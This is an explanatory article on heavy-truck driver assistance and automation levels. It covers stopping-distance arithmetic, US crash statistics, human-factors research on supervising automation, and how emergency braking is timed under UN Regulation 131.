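# AI driver assistance in heavy vehicles and the case for keeping a human driver responsible

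## Heavy vehicles, driver assistance and what the driver remains responsible for

Driver assistance is technology that helps a person drive without replacing them as the driver. In heavy vehicles (large trucks and buses), it relies on cameras, radar and software that recognises other vehicles, people and lane markings. Some systems only warn the driver. Others brake in an emergency, or steer and hold the speed on long highway stretches while the driver supervises. A few companies have run freight trucks with nobody in the cab, which has intensified the debate over whether all other trucks and buses are safer with a person on board who watches the road and is responsible for what happens.

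US statistics define a "large truck" as any truck with a gross vehicle weight rating (the most it may weigh fully loaded) above 10,000 pounds, or 4.5 tonnes, so the category includes delivery trucks as well as tractor-trailers. The federal weight limit on interstate highways is 80,000 pounds, about 36 tonnes, according to Teoh's *Large trucks*, an overview from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund.

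### What assistance leaves to the driver

The simplest systems only warn the driver. A forward collision warning sounds when the truck is closing on something ahead, but the driver does all the braking. Lane-departure and blind-spot alerts work the same way. These systems help only if the driver hears the alert, understands it and responds correctly in time. Mueller, in *Advanced driver assistance*, another IIHS overview, points out that many drivers in lane-departure crashes are asleep or otherwise incapacitated, and an alert is unlikely to help them.

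Automatic emergency braking briefly applies the brakes when a crash is near and the driver has not responded enough. The driver must then take back full control at once. Some lane systems similarly steer a drifting vehicle slightly to bring it back. For the rest of the trip, the driver drives as before.

Continuous control changes the driver's job. Adaptive cruise control adjusts speed to keep a set gap to the vehicle ahead, and lane centring steers to keep the vehicle in the middle of its lane. Together they make up partial automation. The driver steers and brakes less and spends more time checking that the system is doing both properly, ready to step in without a prompt.

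Park (2019), in *Test Drive*, described a then-new Freightliner Cascadia that combined emergency braking, a lane-departure alarm, and lane keeping that worked alongside adaptive cruise control. Park, a trade journalist and former truck driver, drove it about 100 miles on and around the interstate south of Portland, Oregon. The system kept the truck in its lane on wide curves at 65 mph. On tighter curves nearer the city, it sometimes failed because the sideways acceleration was more than it could handle, and the truck began to drift out of its lane. Park felt the wheel go slack and steered back "without even really thinking about it", as a supervising driver should. But Park was there to test the steering, with one of its engineers in the cab, and came away worried that a driver who had grown used to the system might fail to step in at a critical moment.

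### Who watches the road and who must act

Engineers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels, set out by SAE International, an engineering standards body, in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels are easiest to understand by asking who watches the road and who must act when something goes wrong.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who must act |
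|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; it may warn or brake briefly | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver, whether or not an alert comes |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | System | Driver, when the system fails or asks |
| 4 (driverless operation) | Does all the driving in set conditions | System | System |
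| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | System | System |

The main change comes between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the human watches the road the whole time, however little they steer, brake or accelerate. No vehicle on the road today is at Level 5.

SAE International does not count warnings and emergency braking as automation on this scale, because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. A truck with every available alarm and automatic brake is therefore at Level 0 until its driver switches on cruise control or lane centring. (SAE International uses "driver assistance" for Level 1 alone, which is narrower than the ordinary sense.) The level depends on which features are running at the time. Park's Cascadia was at Level 2 while lane keeping and adaptive cruise control were on, and returned to Level 0 once both were off.

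Heavy vehicles mostly divide the work between driver and system in one of three ways. An assisted driver does the driving, with alarms and emergency braking as backup. A supervising driver oversees partial automation. A driverless truck operates at Level 4 and needs no human driver as long as it stays within set conditions, such as particular roads. According to Mueller, Level 4 vehicles are available only through ride-hailing, freight and delivery services. A company still testing such a truck may put a safety driver in the cab, who does the work of a supervising driver even though the system is designed to drive alone. Level 3 falls between supervised and driverless operation, since the driver may stop watching but must be ready to take over. It first reached the US consumer market in Mercedes-Benz cars of the 2024 model year.

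*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) examines how vehicle users, manufacturers and policymakers use the scheme's levels. It finds a gap between the clarity the scheme offers and what these groups understand by it, but also concludes that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise.

### What weight changes

The heaviest trucks weigh 20 to 30 times as much as a car, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Large trucks* (2026). Suppose a fully loaded truck of 80,000 pounds and a car of 4,000 pounds are both travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second).

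A moving vehicle's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. Its stopping distance is the distance it covers before the driver brakes (speed times reaction time) plus the braking distance (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). The figures below assume a deceleration of 0.7 g for the car and 0.5 g for the truck, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This means the car slows by about 15 mph every second and the truck by about 11 mph. Both are reasonable values for hard braking on a dry road with brakes in good condition.

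| At 65 mph | Loaded truck | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 15.3 megajoules | 0.77 megajoules |
| Distance in a 1.5-second reaction | 143 ft (44 m) | 143 ft (44 m) |
| Braking distance | 282 ft (86 m) | 202 ft (61 m) |
| Total stopping distance | 425 ft (130 m) | 345 ft (105 m) |

The truck needs 40% more distance than the car once the brakes are on, and 23% more in total. Both figures fit the IIHS estimate that loaded tractor-trailers need 20% to 40% more distance than cars to stop.

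A heavy vehicle needs more braking force than a light one, but with that force it stops in the same distance, because mass does not appear in the formula for braking distance. Trucks need more distance because their brakes and tyres deliver less deceleration, so maintenance matters a great deal. Teoh cites a study of interstate trucks in North Carolina in 2010–12 that found brake defects in 42% of the crash-involved trucks researchers examined. If worn brakes cut the truck's deceleration to 0.4 g, its total stopping distance grows to 496 feet.

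If the truck and the car are side by side and both drivers brake at the same instant, the truck is still doing 35 mph when it reaches the point where the car stopped, and it needs another eighty feet to stop. At that point it has more than five times the energy the car had at full speed. If it hits a stationary 4,000-pound car at 35 mph and the two move off together, the car's speed changes by 33 mph and the truck's by less than 2, so the people in the car take nearly all of the jolt.

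A driver's attention affects the reaction part of the sum. Three extra seconds of looking elsewhere add 286 feet, slightly more than the truck's braking distance. A warning can reduce that added distance if the driver responds, and automatic braking can reduce it without the driver. Neither can stop the truck in a shorter distance than the brakes and the road surface allow.

### Who dies in large-truck crashes

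Crashes involving large trucks killed 5,340 people in the United States in 2024, down from 5,478 in 2023, according to *Large Trucks* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. CCJ's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* reports that 2024 is the latest year for which NHTSA has published figures by vehicle type. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports that 62% of the dead were in passenger vehicles, 17% were in trucks, and 19% were on foot, on bicycles or on motorcycles. In collisions between one truck and one passenger vehicle, 2,511 people died in the passenger vehicles and 95 in the trucks.

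Large trucks are relatively safe for the people inside them. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* gives 0.28 deaths of truck occupants per 100 million miles travelled by large trucks, against 1.05 deaths of car occupants per 100 million miles travelled by car. Measuring truck safety only by harm to the people on board leaves out most of the harm.

The available figures conflict on whether large trucks are involved in more fatal crashes per mile than passenger vehicles. Teoh reports 4,354 deaths in large-truck crashes in 2023, 65% of them in passenger vehicles, and gives a rate of 1.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles for truck drivers and 1.6 for passenger vehicle drivers. NHTSA's 2023 rate for large trucks is higher, at 1.63. NHTSA does not publish a matching rate for passenger vehicles, but its *Passenger Vehicles* (2025) reports 44,114 of them in fatal crashes over about 2.88 trillion miles, or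 1.53 per 100 million miles, slightly below its rate for trucks.

The most likely reason is a difference in what counts as a large truck. NHTSA now classifies vehicles from manufacturers' data, and its total includes heavy pickups in private use. FreightWaves' *Large truck crash fatalities fell 11% in 2023* gives the inclusion of these pickups as one reason NHTSA's total is higher than another federal agency's. IIHS has since adopted the higher total of 5,478 for 2023 in its yearly tables, so the 4,354 figure and the comparison of 1.3 with 1.6 are best dropped. NHTSA's rate for trucks in 2024 was 1.58.

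Trucks roughly tie with cars per mile despite having several advantages. They do more of their driving on interstates, the safest roads. Commercial drivers need a special licence for trucks rated at 26,001 pounds or more. Among drivers in fatal crashes in 2024, 4% of truck drivers were over the 0.08 blood-alcohol limit, compared with 25% of car drivers. Trucks' disadvantages are their weight and their drivers' long hours. Federal rules allow up to 11 hours of driving in a shift, and Teoh cites IIHS research from 1987 in which drivers past their eighth hour were twice as likely to crash. In a 2005 survey in Pennsylvania, 19% of truck drivers admitted to dozing at the wheel in the past month. Both findings predate the electronic logs that have made the hours rules harder to break since 2017, so today's numbers may well be lower.

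*Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2022* gives a partial indication of how many of these crashes a truck driver with better assistance could prevent. The report comes from FMCSA, the agency that regulates trucking and bus companies. For 63% of the trucks in fatal crashes, the critical event beforehand was another vehicle, person, animal or object in the truck's lane or moving into it. For 24%, it was the truck's own movement or loss of control. FMCSA warns that the data do not cover cause or fault. The 63% also combines situations where driver assistance could help with others where it could do little. Warnings and automatic brakes are designed to help a driver stop for a car that has been standing in a traffic queue for a minute, but no system on the truck can do much about a car that swerves across the centre line 50 feet ahead.

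FMCSA counted 213 buses in fatal crashes in 2022, compared with 5,837 large trucks. The buses included 87 school buses, 74 transit buses and 14 intercity coaches. Because the bus numbers are so low, most conclusions about heavy vehicles drawn from crash records are about trucks.

### The claim in two parts

The case for keeping a human driver responsible combines the claim that assistance makes a responsible driver safer with the claim that a responsible driver makes an automated vehicle safer. Researchers can test the first by comparing the same drivers with and without the technology, but testing the second requires comparing the same automation with and without a human driver.

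Driver assistance can make a human driver safer even if a human supervisor doesn't make an automated truck safer, and vice versa. If emergency braking prevented half of all rear-end crashes by trucks, that would be an excellent reason to fit it, but it wouldn't show whether a person supervising a Level 4 truck adds any safety. If safety drivers often caught serious errors by the automation, they would be making that vehicle safer, but the human and automation together might still crash more than a good driver in an ordinary truck.

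A Level 2 truck needs its driver. Without Park at the wheel, the Cascadia would have left its lane in the tight curves. This shows only that the system is incomplete, as its makers say. It doesn't show whether people supervise the system well enough to do better with it than they would by steering themselves, with warnings and emergency braking as backup. Mueller thinks nobody yet knows whether partial automation improves safety. At Level 4, the value of a human driver is in dispute because the system is designed to work without one.

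"Responsible" can mean that the driver is legally answerable for the vehicle, or that the driver is paying attention and able to act. SAE International's levels describe the role a driver is supposed to play. In its own example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on "still has the role of driver" but is neglecting it. Both claims need a driver who is attentive as well as answerable. Being answerable may well make people pay more attention, but it would take experiments and road data to show how much more after hours of watching a truck steer itself correctly.

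## Theories of why a supervising driver may or may not add safety

Supporters of keeping a driver responsible for an automated truck make three main arguments. The driver also watches the road, can deal with situations the engineers never thought of, and has something to lose in a crash. The case against relying on that driver comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Most of its ideas are older than automated driving and come from radar rooms, chemical plants and cockpits, so it is an open question how well they apply to a truck on a highway.

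### The driver as a backup

Suppose an automated truck misses 1 hazard in 1,000, and an attentive driver also misses 1 in 1,000. (These numbers, and the others in the worked examples below, are invented.) If the misses are independent, both will miss the same hazard only once in a million, so adding the driver cuts the misses a thousandfold.

Nearly all of that gain depends on the word "independent". The general formula is:

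P(both miss) = P(system misses) × P(driver misses, given that the system has missed)

The second term is the supervising driver's miss rate on the hazards the system missed, not the driver's ordinary miss rate. If the driver misses half of those hazards, the pair misses 1 in 2,000, which is half the miss rate of the system alone but 500 times the rate of one in a million.

There are two reasons to expect the driver to miss the same hazards as the system. First, fog or low sun can hide a hazard from both the driver and the camera, and both can miss an unlit trailer across the road at night. Radar helps in some of these cases. Second, the driver may have stopped watching the road, even in perfect weather, because the system is nearly always right.

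A supervising driver must also avoid causing crashes by wrongly overriding the system, and the tolerable rate of wrong overrides falls as the system improves. In this example, the system misses 1,000 out of a million hazards, and the driver prevents a crash in 500 of those cases. The system handles the other 999,000 hazards correctly. If the driver wrongly overrides it in one out of every 2,000 of those, and each override causes a crash, the driver causes about as many crashes as they prevent. If the system missed only 1 in 100,000 hazards and the driver still caught half of the misses, one wrong override in 200,000 would be enough to cancel the benefit.

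Improving the system can make the system and driver together less safe. Say engineers cut the system's misses from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,500, and the driver, seeing fewer errors, relaxes and misses 90% of them instead of half. Together they then miss 1 in 1,667, up from 1 in 2,000. If the engineers reach 1 in 10,000, the two together miss about 1 in 11,000, which is much safer, though the driver contributes very little. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, use the phrase "unsafe valley of automation" for the middle range, which begins where a system needs a person to monitor it for long periods.

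In *DEV*, a framework for adjusting automation to risk, Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) score how far the driver and the vehicle each fall short of being able to do the whole driving task, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the two shortfalls add up to less than 1, the driver and vehicle together have spare capacity. For example, a driver at 0.1 and a vehicle at 0.8 total 0.9. Switching on more automation might cut the vehicle's shortfall to 0.6, but if the driver's rises to 0.4, the total is 1.0 and no spare capacity remains. The framework optimistically assumes that the two cooperate perfectly, and nobody yet has a good way to measure either score on the road.

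### Why it matters who goes first

The roles can also be reversed, so that the person drives and automatic emergency braking is the backup. If the braking system missed half of what the driver missed, the combined miss rate would again be 1 in 2,000, because the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. But reversing the roles changes the miss rates themselves. Steering and braking give the driver a reason to keep watching the road, and boredom doesn't affect a braking system on standby.

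If the driver still misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and a mediocre braking system misses 1 in 10 of those, together they miss 1 in 10,000. That is one-fifth the miss rate of the excellent system with the half-attentive supervisor. To match it, the supervised system would have to miss no more than 1 in 5,000 on its own.

This result assumes that people who drive by hand are alert, and truck drivers often aren't. If a tired driver misses 1 hazard in 200, the driver and the same mediocre automatic brakes together miss 1 in 2,000, the same rate as supervised automation. Drivers may also follow more closely because they trust the brakes. The arithmetic therefore doesn't show that assisted driving is generally safer, but it does show that a fairly crude system backing up an attentive driver can miss fewer hazards than a very good system supervised by an inattentive one.

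### Judgement in situations nobody designed for

A supervising driver may add safety because engineers cannot anticipate everything a truck will meet, and a person with a general understanding of the world may cope with conditions the system was not built for. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate".

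A supervising driver can make a truck safer only if they notice that the situation is outside the system's abilities, work out what to do, and still have time to do it. The system may not help them notice. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021), in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons*, point out that a major malfunction is easy to detect and triggers an emergency procedure, while a minor one can leave the automation running as if nothing were wrong. They also worry about systems that repeatedly move in and out of the conditions they can handle, for example where a road crew hasn't yet repainted the lane markings.

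Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed, but are less effective under time pressure. Human judgement is therefore most useful when the driver has minutes to decide, for example, that the road is too icy to continue, that the load has shifted, or that smoke from a trailer wheel means pulling over. These decisions are a good reason to have a capable person on board, but a much weaker reason to expect that person to catch a steering error in time. Some of them could be made without watching the steering at all.

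Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically where that is simple and cheap, and relying on automatic responses where a failure develops within seconds. The advice on shutdown is hard to apply to trucks. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a truck can stop, but an 80,000-pound truck stopped in a live lane is itself a hazard.

### Something to lose

A driver who could die, go to prison or lose their livelihood has strong reasons to prevent a crash, and software has none. The argument is that these risks motivate the driver to pay attention, and that an attentive driver has fewer crashes.

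Truck drivers risk less physical harm in a collision than car drivers do, because the people in the other vehicle suffer most of it. But truck drivers probably have more to lose legally and professionally, since driving is their job.

A driver also has to feel that they have a stake in the outcome. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study of partial automation, reviews earlier research on the "sense of agency", the experience of causing and controlling an action. This sense tends to decline as automation increases, and people who don't feel they caused something are less ready to accept moral responsibility for it. A driver can therefore know who will be blamed and still not feel in control of the vehicle.

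The step from motivation to attention is the most doubtful. A driver who wants to stay alert may still be unable to, as when fighting off sleep. In that case, liability may only produce what some scholars call a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for something they couldn't control. A company that could lose its business over a crash also has reasons to prevent one, though pressure to deliver on time may work against them.

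### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argues that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. Automation handles the easy parts of the job and leaves the hard parts to an operator who has had less practice and knows less about what is going on.

An operator who runs a plant by hand keeps an up-to-date picture of its state in mind, along with predictions and half-made decisions. Bainbridge noted that operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to build up that picture before taking control. Someone who must take over suddenly has to act on minimal information. The equivalent for a truck driver is knowing which car has been staying beside the trailer and how the brakes felt on the last descent. A supervising driver has to make a deliberate effort to notice these things, which someone driving by hand picks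 up without trying.

Automation can also hide a problem by correcting for it, so that everything looks normal until the controller reaches the limit of what it can correct. Lane centring, for example, could steadily compensate for a strong crosswind and then hand control back to the driver when the truck is hardest to steer. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously for this reason.

The paper's boldest claim is that monitoring is an "impossible task". A company installs an automatic system because it makes decisions better or faster than a person, then asks the person to check them. The person can't follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

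This argument is more convincing for a chemical plant than for a truck. A driver doesn't need to follow the software's reasoning to see that the truck is leaving its lane. Park caught that kind of error by feel in the Cascadia. The argument is stronger for errors that only become apparent late, such as failing to register a stopped car ahead. By the time the driver can tell that the truck isn't slowing, much of the braking distance may be gone.

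*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the irony outside transport, to software agents that carry out tasks for people, and argues that people find it harder to intervene reliably as the agents become more capable.

### Why watching is hard

The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying monitoring in 1943, when British aircrew were missing German submarines on their radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known laboratory task, people watched a clock hand for rare irregular movements and caught fewer of them as time passed, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, but a truck driver's shift lasts many times longer.

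A falling detection rate can mean two different things, as Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, explain in a review of 75 years of research. The watcher may have become worse at telling a fault from normal running, or may want more evidence before reacting. Signal detection theory separates these with a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a driver at first catches 90% of faults and reacts needlessly to 10% of harmless events, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. Later the driver catches only 70% of faults. If needless reactions have fallen to 2%, d′ is still about 2.6, and the driver sees as well as before but is more reluctant to act. If needless reactions are still at 10%, d′ has dropped to 1.8, and the driver is seeing less. *Beyond detection rate* makes the related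 criticism that studies reporting only detection rates cannot distinguish reluctance to act from a decline in what the driver sees.

The remedy depends on whether supervising drivers are reluctant to believe in a fault or have become less sensitive to the signs of one. Practice with realistic faults might cure reluctance, because someone who expects a fault is quicker to believe in one. Lost sensitivity calls for a change in the task. Researchers also disagree about the cause of the decline. Some theories described in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* treat monitoring as demanding work that uses up mental resources, which suggests that drivers need rest breaks. George and colleagues attribute the decline in supervising drivers to having too little to do, in which case more activity might help.

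Laboratory signals are often faint and brief, unlike a drifting truck, and a highway offers bends, traffic and weather to look at, so the half-hour figure shouldn't be treated as a limit for truck drivers. Driving by hand on an empty interstate is also monotonous, so a supervising driver should be compared with a real truck driver in the sixth hour of a shift. The direction of the effect probably does carry over to trucks, since partial automation removes the small corrections that make a dull road less dull.

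Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a discussion in which 11 Dutch driving examiners urged designers not to make monitoring a key task for drivers. The examiners also doubted that training would be enough, because monitoring demands long preparation and personal qualities that many people lack.

### Trusting too much and too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for how people use automation and go wrong with it. *Use* is a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, in which people trust automation beyond what it can do and so check it too little. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would help. *Abuse* is the automation of functions by designers and managers who don't consider the effect on the people involved, which leaves the human with whatever role remains.

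*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of too much trust in automation and one of too little. When the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

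According to the theory of overreliance, a driver's trust grows when a system works well. Each check takes a little effort and finds nothing, so the driver checks less often and then misses the rare failure. The theory's weak point is its assumption that trust must grow beyond what the system's performance justifies. Checking a reliable system less often can be sensible, and a driver who has seen it fail on tight curves may watch closely there and relax elsewhere. The danger is in failures too rare for a single driver to have experienced and learned from.

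Disuse is the greater risk for the assisted driver, and false alarms usually cause it. Suppose a forward collision warning judges 10,000 situations, of which 10 are real hazards. If it catches 99% of the hazards and sounds in 1% of the harmless cases, the driver hears about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones. Real hazards are so rare that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. Parasuraman and Riley noted that designers often ignore this when they set the threshold for an alarm. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more hazards.

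*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods showing that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when false alarms are relatively rare. Automatic emergency braking avoids part of the false-alarm problem because it acts even if the driver has learned to ignore the warning, but a false activation makes the truck brake hard unnecessarily.

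### Skill that goes unused

Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially timing and the sense of how much to do. After months of monitoring, an experienced operator may therefore have become an inexperienced one, yet must take over when something has already gone wrong and more skill than usual is needed. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, by de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, also lists deskilling among six pitfalls of automation.

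The argument that supervising erodes a driver's emergency skills assumes that the automated part of the job is what maintains them. This is only partly true for trucks. A driver who supervises on the interstate still backs into loading docks and drives through towns by hand. The skill most at risk is handling a heavy vehicle at speed, but even manual highway driving gives little practice in violent swerves or jackknifing trailers. Drivers are more likely to get worse at keeping lane position, maintaining following distance and braking gently on a long descent.

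The loss of manual skill may also take a generation to show. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them manually. Today's truck drivers learned without lane centring, so results from them could make supervision look safer than it will be with drivers who learned with it. As remedies, Bainbridge suggested a period of hands-on control in every shift or simulator practice. A trucking company could adopt the first immediately.

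### Meaningful human control

The principle of "meaningful human control" began in the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed it into two necessary conditions and applied them to automated driving. They argue that being present is not enough for control, because a person may be able to push a button but lack the information, options or mental capacity to use it well.

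The first condition is *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that matter to those reasons, so that it would behave differently if the reasons or facts were different. They give the example of an image classifier that correctly separated wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background. A truck that slows for roadworks only because they are on its map has the same flaw. People want trucks to slow there because there are workers on the road, but this truck responds only to the map, so it won't slow for a crew working somewhere unmapped.

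The reasons a system tracks can belong to people other than the driver. For example, a speed limiter that holds a truck at 65 mph while its driver presses the accelerator may be tracking the reasons of lawmakers or the fleet's managers.

*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects. The condition is not met if engineers know that lane centring fails on tight curves but assume that drivers will deal with it, while drivers know they are answerable but think the system can manage any curve, because no single person has both kinds of understanding.

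That requirement is easy to lose in practice. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a scoring table for tracing that covers four aspects, including understanding the system and understanding one's responsibility. The table takes the best score any person achieves on each aspect, then uses the lowest of those four scores as the result. Taken literally, it would give the engineers and drivers above a good score, because one group or the other excels at each aspect.

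Calvert and colleagues apply both conditions to an imaginary platoon of three trucks, connected wirelessly so that the followers can drive close behind the leader. The leading driver expects the automation to change lanes before a work zone, realises late that it won't, and swerves. The truck behind can't copy such a sharp manoeuvre and signals its driver to take over with 1.5 seconds, or about 30 metres, left. The driver has been watching properly but can't react in time, and both following trucks crash into the work zone.

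The researchers find that tracking was largely satisfied because the system still served the drivers' general aims, though the following drivers had no say in whether to trust it on the approach. They find that tracing fails because the leader misunderstood the system, the following driver could not control the truck, and the designers had built the system for different conditions. A person or the system was always operating each truck, but no person had meaningful control at the critical moment. They add that control was already lacking before the crash, when everything seemed fine.

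The case shows how a design can make a driver formally responsible without giving them any real control. The theory doesn't settle whether trucks need drivers. Control in this sense can belong to designers or operators far from the road, so a driverless truck could in principle satisfy both conditions. Satisfying them also doesn't make a truck safe, because they concern only who controls a system and can fairly answer for it. Crash rates have to be measured separately.

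### What the evidence can test

If supervision wears down attention, drivers using partial automation should look away more, and notice the system's errors later, as a trip goes on and as trouble-free weeks add up. The effect should be stronger with more reliable systems. If truck drivers caught errors as quickly in their third hour as in their first ten minutes, that would be strong evidence against the vigilance argument, at least over that span. Loss of skill should instead appear as rougher steering and braking after a takeover, even among drivers who noticed the problem promptly.

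Researchers can use crash records to test whether it is safer for the system to back up the driver or for the driver to supervise the system. Emergency braking, which backs up the driver, should reduce the crashes it targets unless false activations lead drivers to switch it off or drivers offset the benefit by taking more risks. Adding continuous steering and speed control, which the driver supervises, should bring a smaller further reduction, and could increase crashes if drivers stop checking.

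Investigators can look for crashes in which the system and the driver both missed the same hazard. If the driver is an independent backup, both should very rarely miss a large, visible obstacle in clear weather. Repeated crashes of that kind would suggest that drivers had stopped looking, since the obstacles weren't hard to see.

For trucks designed to drive themselves, any comparison with and without a supervising driver should weigh the times the driver prevents a crash against the times the driver wrongly overrides the system. The value of the driver's judgement will be the hardest to measure, because the situations that call for it are rare and, when a driver pulls over because a trailer wheel smells hot, there is no crash to record.

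## How warnings, emergency braking and steering support are designed around the driver

On a single trip, a new long-haul truck can use one system that backs up the driver and another that the driver must back up. In Daimler Truck's Mercedes-Benz Actros, the emergency-braking system, Active Brake Assist 6 Plus, steps in if the driver misses a hazard. The truck also offers Active Drive Assist 3, which Daimler Truck (2025) classes as Level 2, so the driver must step in if the system makes a mistake. These two roles call for different choices about when the system acts, how hard it acts and how the driver can stop it.

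### An emergency stop, second by second

Suppose a truck is approaching a queue of stopped traffic at 56 mph (90 km/h, or 25 metres per second), about the top speed that limiters allow heavy trucks in Europe. The driver is looking at something else.

These systems detect objects long before a collision is imminent. *Daimler delivers automation, leaves truck drivers in control*, from Today's Trucking, describes an older Freightliner system whose sensors tracked up to 40 objects within 800 feet, about ten seconds away at this speed. Radar has the longer range, while the camera helps confirm that an object needs attention. The American version of Active Brake Assist 6 combines one long-range radar, four short-range radars and a camera, according to Daimler Truck North America's *Freightliner Expands Detroit Assurance Safety Features* (2026).

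The software then estimates the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A queue 100 metres ahead of this truck is 4 seconds away. The estimate assumes that neither vehicle changes speed, so it can be badly wrong when the vehicle in front is braking. One second after a car 40 metres ahead of the truck starts braking at 0.7 g, the formula gives 5.3 seconds, but the truck will hit the car in 2.4 seconds.

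UN Regulation 131, issued by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the minimum standard for emergency braking on heavy vehicles in Europe. The United States does not apply it. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 131 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), a Spanish version the EU published for reference, requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking if the truck is closing too fast for the system to prevent the crash by itself. Braking typically starts one to two seconds before the predicted crash, according to *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles* (Seiniger, 2021), a presentation from Germany's federal road research institute. The table shows a system that warns as late as the rule allows and brakes two seconds before the predicted crash. It assumes a deceleration of 0.5 g, as in the earlier stopping distances, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to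 react.

| Time to collision | Distance to queue | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 s | 332 ft (101 m) | Last chance for a warning that lets the driver stop in time |
| 2.8 s | 230 ft (70 m) | The system warns the driver |
| 2.5 s | 209 ft (64 m) | Last chance for full braking to prevent the crash |
| 2.0 s | 164 ft (50 m) | The system brakes fully |
| 0 | 0 | The truck hits the queue at 26 mph (42 km/h) |

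The warning is almost useless here because a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would reach the brake pedal 0.7 seconds after the system had started braking. The automatic braking helps much more, reducing the truck's energy when it hits the queue to about a fifth of what it would otherwise have been.

Active Brake Assist 6 Plus starts slowing the truck during the warning. Mercedes-Benz Trucks' *Safety assistance systems* describes a visual and audible alert with simultaneous partial braking, followed by full braking if the driver doesn't react. In the previous generation, according to FleetOwner, the alert came first and partial braking second. Detroit Diesel's *Advancing the Standard of Active Brake Assist* calls the partial braking in the American version "a physical warning", because the driver feels the truck slow down.

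Partial braking also buys distance. Say a system warns the driver at 3.5 seconds and brakes fully 1.5 seconds later. If the truck keeps its speed in between, it hits the queue at 26 mph, as before. If it slows at just 0.2 g during the warning, it stops about 8 feet short. (These timings are illustrative and are not Daimler's.)

The driver can overrule the system at any point in the sequence. Under Regulation 131, the driver can cancel the warning and the braking by any direct action that shows awareness of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or swerving far enough to avoid the collision. This lets a driver steer into an empty lane when braking would be worse. But a startled driver can also floor the accelerator by mistake, and the pedal's position alone isn't enough to distinguish that from a deliberate override.

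### What the rule requires and what manufacturers add

Regulation 131 limits how fast a heavy truck may still be going when it hits a car ahead, assuming the driver does nothing. The limits fit a simple calculation almost exactly. If a truck closing at speed *v* starts braking *t* seconds before impact with deceleration *a*, then:

impact speed² = v² − 2 × a × v × t

The right-hand column uses 2 seconds and 0.5 g.

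| Closing speed | Highest impact speed allowed | Calculated impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 km/h (43 mph) | 0 | 0 |
| 80 km/h (50 mph) | 28 km/h (17 mph) | 27 km/h |
| 90 km/h (56 mph) | 42 km/h (26 mph) | 42 km/h |

The rule therefore requires roughly what a truck with ordinary brakes can achieve if the system waits until two seconds before impact to brake. To avoid the crash at 90 km/h, a truck would have to brake earlier, brake at 0.64 g, or lose speed during the warning. At 65 mph, a common speed for American trucks, a truck with the same system would still hit the queue at 37 mph.

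These limits are much stricter than the old ones. According to Seiniger, the previous version required a truck approaching a stationary car at 80 km/h to slow by only 20 km/h, so it could still hit the car at 60 km/h. The new limits have applied to new truck models since September 2025 and will apply to all newly registered trucks from September 2028. Active Brake Assist 6 Plus, which Daimler Truck's *Line of sight, fatigue, surroundings* (2025) announced for February 2026, already meets the 2028 requirement.

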